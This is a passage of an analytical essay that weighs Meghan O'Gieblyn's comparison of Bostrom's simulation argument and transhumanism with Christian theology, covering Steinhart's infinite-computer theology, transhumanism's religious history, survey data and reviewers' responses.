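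These limited creators make O'Gieblyn's comparison with the design argument more plausible, since Hume's objection applies to both. They also cast doubt on her phrase "for all its supposed 'naturalism,'" which seems to assume that a designer undermines the hypothesis's claim to be naturalistic. Chalmers once thought so too, but the simulation idea changed his mind, because a creator who is a natural being in a larger natural world is consistent with naturalism.

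Some philosophers use simulators to defend belief in God. People have long argued that a good and omnipotent God would prevent earthquakes, diseases and other evils that no one's free choice brings about. One traditional reply was that demons freely choose to cause them, though there is little evidence that they do. Bostrom explains that simulators could take the demons' place. They would be responsible for the natural evils of our world, while the base reality that God created might have none. Barry Dainton argues in *Natural Evil* that the real possibility of such non-divine world-makers greatly reduces the problem. The simulators in this defense can't be God in disguise, because they are introduced to take the blame that would otherwise fall on God.

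### Steinhart's infinite computer

Steinhart has gone further than anyone else in turning Bostrom's argument into traditional theology, and the steps he has to add show how far apart the two are. His 2010 paper starts from Bostrom's remark that simulations can be stacked. If our universe, U₀, runs on a computer H₁, then H₁ is in a deeper universe U₁, where a civilization C₁ built it. Steinhart argues that any reasoning that makes it plausible that we live in a simulation applies equally to C₁. So U₁ runs on a computer H₂ in a universe U₂, and so on without end. He also thinks a finite number of levels would be arbitrary, since we could always ask why there are n and not n + 1. Each deeper universe has to exist for at least one computational step before and after the one it simulates, and the machines become more powerful and their builders more intelligent at each deeper level.

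This first step already goes beyond Bostrom. His formula can bring the simulated fraction of observers close to 1 but never to 1, because it also counts the original histories. It therefore does not imply that everyone lives in a simulation. The inhabitants of base reality could reason exactly as we do and wrongly conclude that they are simulated. Bostrom allows for an endless regress in his FAQ, but only as a possibility that his method of counting observers in an infinite world might have to handle.

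Steinhart next builds a cosmological argument. He thinks a chain of causes could go back forever, so he sets aside the version that denies this. Following Leibniz, he asks why the whole series of finite computers exists, and answers that the best explanation is an infinite computer. He calls it Hω, after the symbol for the smallest number greater than all the finite ones. An ordinary computer, even one with unlimited memory, works at a finite speed. Hω would have to be at least an accelerating Turing machine, an idealized computer that can complete infinitely many steps in a finite time. It would run every finite universe at every moment, without being run by anything itself. Steinhart identifies it with God.

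Steinhart's design argument has the same structure, with an endless series of designers and God as their limit. In it, civilizations take the place of computers, and each civilization looks like a single mind to the beings it has designed.

The existence of a number beyond all the finite numbers doesn't show that there is a machine to match it, and the existence of Hω needs explaining as much as the existence of the others. Steinhart answers that creative minds are interested in whatever is interesting, and that this kind of value may be enough to bring itself and everything else into being. He admits that this answer "risks triviality" but says it is no worse off than other theories with a self-justifying God. At the end of the paper he is still suspicious of infinite regresses, including his own.

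Steinhart finds the resulting theology closer to Neoplatonism than to Christian theism. Neoplatonists, beginning with Plotinus in the third century, held that all reality flows from a single source, the One, through a series of levels, each producing a less real one. Steinhart's levels are related as hardware to software, and he considers the hardware more real and the software merely virtual. In his afterlife, the dead could return to life one level deeper each time and gradually approach God, much as the Neoplatonic self returns to its source. Like Plotinus, he accounts for suffering on aesthetic grounds. He expects the simulators to take more trouble to preserve interesting lives, which implies that people should try to lead them.

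The paper partly supports O'Gieblyn, since a philosopher could so easily recast two classical arguments for God in Bostrom's terms. But she is wrong about which theology they lead to. She has in mind the creationist tradition, in which God deliberately makes the world, and Steinhart says that his picture does not depict the Judeo-Christian creator. He also has to put God at the far end of an infinite line of simulators, because the simulators themselves cannot fill God's role. Her objection that origins are "only pushed back one degree" is sound for the same reason. Information Insights makes this objection from the theist's side, adding that a simulator with advanced technology would show as many signs of design as we do.

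Others argue more directly for God. Chris Sunami (2019), in *Saints & Simulators 18*, writes that Bostrom demonstrated the probability of God's existence by "the exact same line of argument" he used for the simulation. Bostrom claimed to demonstrate neither, and *The Simulation Argument* records that his website labels David Pearce's remark about a Creator an "exaggerated compliment." Jeff Grupp (2021), in *The Implantation Argument*, does offer a proof of God from simulation theory, but he starts from the premise that neither indivisible atoms nor endlessly divisible stuff could make up a world extended in space and time, so our experience can't represent a physical world outside the mind. Someone could accept everything in Bostrom's paper and still reject that premise.

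### Whether ancestry counts against an argument

Bostrom's account of how he came up with the simulation argument suggests that it didn't come from theology. His doctoral research was on probability and self-locating belief, which concerns how confident you should be about who and where you are, and he had separately been thinking about future technology. For a couple of years he tried out a rough version of the argument during coffee breaks at conferences on colleagues, who found it mildly interesting but changed the subject. Then, walking to the gym one evening while he was a lecturer at Yale, he saw how to make it rigorous. People aren't always aware of what has influenced them, so a religious influence is still possible, but anyone who asserts one needs more evidence than a resemblance between the argument and theology.

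Some writers treat the religious label as damaging in itself. Current Affairs' *Unfortunately We Are Not Living in a "Simulation"* (2022) calls the idea "a dangerous new religious belief." Rizwan Virk (2025), in *The simulation hypothesis as a new technoscientific religious narrative*, says it is becoming a "religion for atheists," and the playwright Matthew Gasda, in *Are you living in a simulation?*, argues that Bostrom's carefully stated argument has turned into a simulation religion. But Virk and Gasda are describing what people have made of the idea, which is no evidence that the argument came from religion, let alone that it is unsound.

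Sam Harris's response to the simulation argument is useful evidence because he has spent much of his career attacking religion. In *Is Religion True in the Matrix?*, he points out that our descendants might build Mormonism into a simulated world on a whim, in which case Jesus really might return on clouds of glory. He finds this result very strange, but says it isn't obvious to him that anything is wrong with Bostrom's argument.

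Descent from theology would count against the simulation argument if the argument had inherited a mistake. The best-known flaw in Paley's argument is that natural selection explains the eye without a designer. Bostrom's argument doesn't share this flaw, since he can accept everything biologists say about how eyes evolved. He also doesn't try to explain why there is a universe, so the difficulty about origins isn't a mistake in his reasoning. And if resembling theology could discredit the simulation hypothesis, the same resemblance could make theology more credible. Hübner asks in Christianity Today whether the hypothesis makes religious belief a little less irrational than secular people assume.

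A religious inheritance could do more harm where Bostrom relies on judgment about how many civilizations survive and how many of those want to simulate their ancestors. A person who longs for a creator or an afterlife may find it obvious that many civilizations do both. Bostrom thinks that many, if not all, of the people who find one of his three options obvious are overconfident. A wish left over from religion may be one reason some of them choose the third, that we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

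## What the comparison says about tech culture, and how reviewers took it

O'Gieblyn thinks that such wishes are common in Silicon Valley, even among people who dismiss religion. Most of her evidence comes from transhumanism, which she writes about far more than Bostrom's argument. In the version of her 2017 essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, she calls transhumanist theories about the future "a secular outgrowth of Christian eschatology." To show that one grew out of the other, she offers a history as well as a resemblance.

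### From resurrection to uploading

In WNYC Studios' *Salvation Through Technology?*, O'Gieblyn says it took her years to notice the resemblance between transhumanism and what she learned at Bible school, partly because most transhumanists call themselves atheists. Her teachers divided history into stages in which God reveals his truth, and taught that we live in the last stage before the Millennial Kingdom, when Christ returns. Kurzweil divides evolution into epochs and puts us in the fifth, when human intelligence begins to merge with technology. He expects the Singularity to come next, when people will move onto computers.

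Her history follows Christians who hoped to achieve the resurrection by technical means. In the thirteenth century, the friar Roger Bacon tried to make an elixir of life that would mimic the effects of the resurrection. In the nineteenth, the Russian Orthodox ascetic Nikolai Fedorov argued that people could direct their own evolution and raise the dead through "knowledge and common labour." Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and paleontologist, proposed in 1949 that a global network of machines would one day let human minds merge, leading to an "Omega Point" at which humanity would join with God. His friend Julian Huxley, a secular humanist, kept much of this vision but dropped the theology. Huxley suggested the name "Transhumanism" in a 1951 lecture.

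Dante coined an Italian word in the *Paradiso* for passing beyond the human, and an English translator wrote in 1814 of a "transhuman change." In The Nation's *The Religious Foundations of Transhumanism* (2024), O'Gieblyn says Teilhard probably got the word from Dante ("I imagine") and that Huxley seems to have got it from Teilhard. Other links are closer to guesses than the one between Teilhard and Huxley, which is the strongest because the two men exchanged ideas.

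Even if every link holds, this is a history of ideas about how the world ends, while the simulation hypothesis is about how it began. O'Gieblyn calls Kurzweil's book "secular eschatology" and, in the same interview, calls the simulation hypothesis "a technological creation myth." Both allow for an afterlife, since someone could run us again if we are software. But nothing she reports about Bacon, Fedorov, Teilhard or Huxley involves a simulated world, so the history supports her view of transhumanism much better than her view of Bostrom.

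She also finds transhumanists repeating early Christian disputes. Gnostic sects held that only the soul would survive death, while other Christians insisted on a resurrection of the body. Transhumanists are similarly split over whether to upload the mind or to preserve or rebuild the body. In Wenger's *An Interview with Wired's Spiritual Advisor Meghan O'Gieblyn*, she says that theologians such as Tertullian and Origen asked whether a person God reassembled from a corpse would still be the same person, and whether God would have to restore lost hair and fingernails. Transhumanists ask whether a perfect digital copy of your brain would be you. Kurzweil compares consciousness to the pattern of ripples in a river, which persists while the water changes, and O'Gieblyn says that Origen used the same metaphor.

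In her essay, O'Gieblyn complains that transhumanists argue about these questions "as though they were the first to consider them." Their ideas may overlap with Christian ones because they were inherited from Christianity, or because anyone who promises life after the death of the body has to say what survives, and there are only so many answers. Not all transhumanists are as forgetful as she suggests, either. She quotes Steinhart as one who sounds like a church father, but his papers show that he knew the theological tradition and used it on purpose.

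O'Gieblyn thinks the movement appeals to people because it promises to restore, through science, the hopes that science destroyed. Her account draws on the sociologist Max Weber's idea of disenchantment, the loss of the belief that the natural world carries purpose and meaning. Weber predicted in 1917 that "academic prophets" would present science as a new revelation, and he thought people with religious longings would do better to go to church. O'Gieblyn tells Wenger that she finds this prescient. She admires Christians who try to reconcile new technology with their faith, and is more skeptical of "stone-cold materialists" who expect to live forever in the cloud.

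Grief is sometimes a simpler explanation than religious inheritance. Kurzweil has kept his late father's music, letters and diaries in a storage unit, and once used such material to make a chatbot of him. Kurzweil may want his father back whether or not he has inherited anything from Christianity.

### The view from outside

In the last extract from chapter 8 on MindBlog, O'Gieblyn broadens her complaint, citing the physicist Niels Bohr's remark that humans cannot understand the world beyond "our necessarily prejudiced conceptual frame." This may be why the multiverse theory, which holds that ours is one of many universes, and "other attempts to transcend our anthropocentric outlook" seem to her a form of bad faith. They are meant to be modest about humanity's place in reality, yet they describe all of reality from a position no human can occupy. "There is no Archimedean point," she writes,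 meaning no fixed place outside the world from which to see it as we once imagined God did.

She does not name the simulation hypothesis in that sentence, but her complaint would readily apply to it. The simulators take God's place as observers who can see our universe from outside. People who accept the hypothesis can't see it from there, but they can believe that an engineer much like themselves can.

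The complaint is a weak objection to Bostrom's reasoning, though. His indifference principle is meant for people who can't get outside their situation, and he doesn't claim to know what other civilizations do. His simulators may be simulated too, in which case they can't see all of reality either. Astronomers also lack an Archimedean point, yet they can reason honestly about galaxies beyond the range of their telescopes. O'Gieblyn's charge is more convincing against the satisfaction of having seen through reality while everyone else is still fooled.

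Her dislike of the outside view extends to practical uses of machine learning. When she struggled at Bible school with doctrines that seemed unethical, her professors told her that God's ways were higher than ours. She told WNYC that she later heard the same defense of machine-learning systems used in criminal justice, medicine and finance. Their designers could not explain how the systems reached their conclusions, but defenders said the machines had more data and understood the world in ways we can't. In The Millions' *Through the Human Lens* (2021), she answers that we have to understand the world on our own terms.

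### Refutation, diagnosis or sympathy

When Brooke Gladstone of WNYC asked whether she believed the simulation hypothesis, O'Gieblyn said, "I don't buy it," and added that she once had. She called it a form of creationism that satisfies many of the same longings, since it implies that we are here for a purpose and may have an afterlife. She also said nobody can prove it false. Neither these remarks nor her objection about origins shows that the hypothesis is false.

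O'Gieblyn admits that she still feels some of the attraction she is diagnosing. She tells The Millions that although she no longer believes in a divine creator, she finds it "very difficult to resist seeing the world as a created object," especially in moments of wonder. She then raises the objection that people who make things see the world as something made, and now see it as the machine they have just invented. But she doesn't think we can stop seeing the world in human terms, which is why she admires the Christian doctrine of the incarnation, in which God had to become human for us to understand him.

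By 2024 she had less patience with the industry's leaders. She told The Nation that longtermism, the view that we should give great moral weight to people who may live in the far future, recycles transhumanist ideas under another name. It reminded her of her childhood church, whose members saw no point in worrying about the climate because God was going to destroy the world anyway. The comparison is strained, because longtermists think our choices can change the distant future, whereas the church thought nothing could.

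In that interview, she says that people who build new technologies treat them as the next stage of evolution, and that the public accepts them as inevitable. If history has no built-in goal, people are choosing to build them and could choose otherwise. That conclusion does not depend on whether the simulation argument is sound. It applies less to the simulation hypothesis than to predictions about technology, because people cannot choose whether they are simulated.

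### Why people believe it

A resemblance between two sets of ideas doesn't show why people hold either of them. O'Gieblyn's evidence about simulation believers consists mostly of her own history, articles she found through a forum, and friends who tell her that of course we live in a simulation. She also told WNYC that people of her generation find the idea convincing partly because they know stories like *The Matrix*, an explanation that has little to do with religion.

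A 2023 survey of online rationalists, many of whom know Bostrom's work, gives some idea of what a technical and mostly irreligious group believes. It drew 558 responses, and more than half of the people who gave a field worked or studied in computing. About two-thirds described themselves as atheists and not spiritual. The median answer for the probability that we live in a simulation was 10%, compared with 1% for the existence of God. O'Gieblyn could say that these people have returned to the idea of a creator under another name, though they could reply that they find a simulation more likely because they know computers exist. The respondents were volunteers from one community, and the figures don't show which explanation is right.

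About a quarter of the people surveyed came from families of committed theists. If the hypothesis appeals to a longing left over from religion, those respondents should on average rate it as more likely than people from atheist families do. But O'Gieblyn also says, in The Nation, that it appeals to cognitive biases that lead all people to see design and purpose everywhere. In that case upbringing might make no difference. She moves between the two explanations without choosing, although only the first traces the belief to Christianity.

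Wishful thinking also does not fully explain belief in the hypothesis, which is not especially comforting. The simulators might be indifferent to us or switch us off. A frightening doctrine can still be religious, as the Christian belief in hell shows, but its believers must have some reason besides comfort for holding it. Some people may have followed Bostrom's argument and think it is good, a possibility O'Gieblyn hardly considers.

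### Reviewers

Most reviewers admired *God, Human, Animal, Machine*, but few discussed its treatment of simulation. The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews did, calling the simulation idea "a theory O'Gieblyn reads as old creationist wine in new bottles." The review lists it, along with the idea of a group consciousness emerging online, among several cases in which scientists can't escape "a kind of modified God-talk." The reviewer doesn't argue for or against O'Gieblyn's reading, and faults the book mainly for digressions.

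Ed Simon makes much more of the comparison in the Chicago Review of Books. He begins with Thomas Mudge, a London watchmaker who improved the mechanism that regulates a watch's gears, then moves to Paley's watch and on to Musk and Bostrom. Simon thinks O'Gieblyn cares less about whether Paley's argument works than about why he chose a watch. On his reading, people describe minds and the cosmos in terms of the leading technology of their time, and these metaphors "smuggle" a sense of the sacred into a secular age. This version of her thesis is easier to defend than her own, because it can be true of how people talk about simulations even if Bostrom does not argue from design.

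The reviewer in The Point treats O'Gieblyn's reading of Bostrom as part of the story of her loss of faith. She came to read about simulations while trying to get her bearings in a secular world. The reviewer prefers her ambivalence to sweeping attacks on technology as a new religion, because it is easier to find transhumanism outlandish "than it is to account for its pushes and pulls." On this reading, the comparison with theology is a reason to take the enthusiasts seriously rather than dismiss them.

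None of these three reviewers disputes O'Gieblyn's reading of Bostrom or tests it against his reasoning. Other reviewers don't mention simulation. In her review for The New York Times, which Picciano reprints in *New Book*, Becca Rothfeld writes that many tech-utopians who boast of their affinity with the Enlightenment hold "quasi-religious worldviews," and gives transhumanism as her example. She is more interested in O'Gieblyn's defense of the first person, which is the constructive side of O'Gieblyn's complaint about the view from outside. Rothfeld praises her for using "I" in a way that admits she is speaking from a particular place.

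In *All the Eternal Questions*, Art Edwards (2021) accepts the parallel between digital and Christian afterlives but has doubts about the digital one. He wonders whether Apple and Google might run rival Singularities that compete for his soul, and whether the mean people he has met online will get in. He sees no reason to expect a utopia if we keep anything close to our present minds, and if we don't, he thinks whatever is in the computer isn't us. These are good questions about uploading, but they don't bear on whether someone has already simulated us.

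Goran Ðermanović (2023), who reviewed *God, Human, Animal, Machine* for *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, comes closest to dissent. He says that "some parallels might be contestable" and that some readers may find certain connections speculative, but he doesn't say which ones, and he recommends the book unreservedly. A Christian reviewer who also doesn't discuss simulation praises O'Gieblyn's honesty in seeing that her doubts count against materialists as well as believers. Walter Cummins, in the California Review of Books, focuses on her attachment to a robot dog and a chatbot, while The Marginalian (2023) focuses on the hunger for meaning in an age of algorithms. The simulation hypothesis occupies part of one chapter in a book of about 300 pages, so the reviewers' silence about it is unsurprising and should not count as agreement.

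### Believers and other readers

Some Christians welcomed the comparison. Peterson called the 2017 essay excellent, and the Christian Transhumanist Podcast invited her on as a guest. The notes to that episode, Redding and O'Gieblyn (2017), *Meghan O'Gieblyn's Strange Journey into Transhumanism*, describe losing faith as losing a story about history, and credit both transhumanism and Christianity with embracing "history's dramatic significance." Christian transhumanists see the likeness she found as a point in transhumanism's favor.

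*We are probably not Sims* (2020), published in the journal *Science and Christian Belief* before her book, takes the opposite line. It treats Christian theology and belief in the simulation hypothesis as "mutually exclusive world-views" and advises theologians not to adapt their doctrines to the hypothesis. If humans have souls, a computer running the right program might not be conscious, and Bostrom's argument would fail at its first assumption. This disagreement is compatible with O'Gieblyn's view, since serving the same purpose can make two creation stories rivals.

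Others have independently made religious comparisons. A Big Think column likens Bostrom's world to Calvin's, with hyper-intelligent gamers in God's role and humans as puppets who think they are free. O'Gieblyn studied Calvinist theology and objected to its doctrine that God decides before people are born whether they will be saved, but in her interviews she connects that God with opaque algorithms, not with simulators. The column's comparison doesn't fit Bostrom well. His simulators could interfere with people's decisions, but his argument doesn't require them to, and a simulated brain could reach its decisions by the same processes as a biological one.

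IFLScience's *The Matrix of Reality* calls belief in the hypothesis another form of faith because nobody can prove or disprove it, and cites the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder's view that it "is not a scientific argument." O'Gieblyn makes the same complaint about proof. But a claim can be untestable without being religious, and philosophers defend many untestable claims that nobody would call a faith.

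Some people accept the religious description of the simulation hypothesis and still hold the idea. *Evolving narratives* (2025), a blog post, presents talk of a simulator as "a modern instantiation of a tale as old as time" and uses computer science to defend the possibility of miracles. A programmer who changes one bit in a virtual machine's memory breaks no physical law in the world where the computer is. By analogy, an event that looked impossible to us could be an ordinary operation for whoever runs our universe.

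The Kurzweil Library features O'Gieblyn's essay, and Kurzweil emailed her after reading it. She recalls in The Nation that he said he liked the piece and that people can speak of anything transcendent only in metaphor. He said religious people were using pre-modern metaphors for the future, while he was using technological ones. She took him to imply that they were all talking about the same thing, which she found a little eerie, given her background. If he is right, her parallels don't show that transhumanism is Christianity in disguise, because both would be attempts to describe something neither group has seen. He also sent her a signed copy of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, with a note telling her to enjoy the age of spiritual machines. He didn't capitalize the phrase, so she could not tell whether he meant the book or the era.
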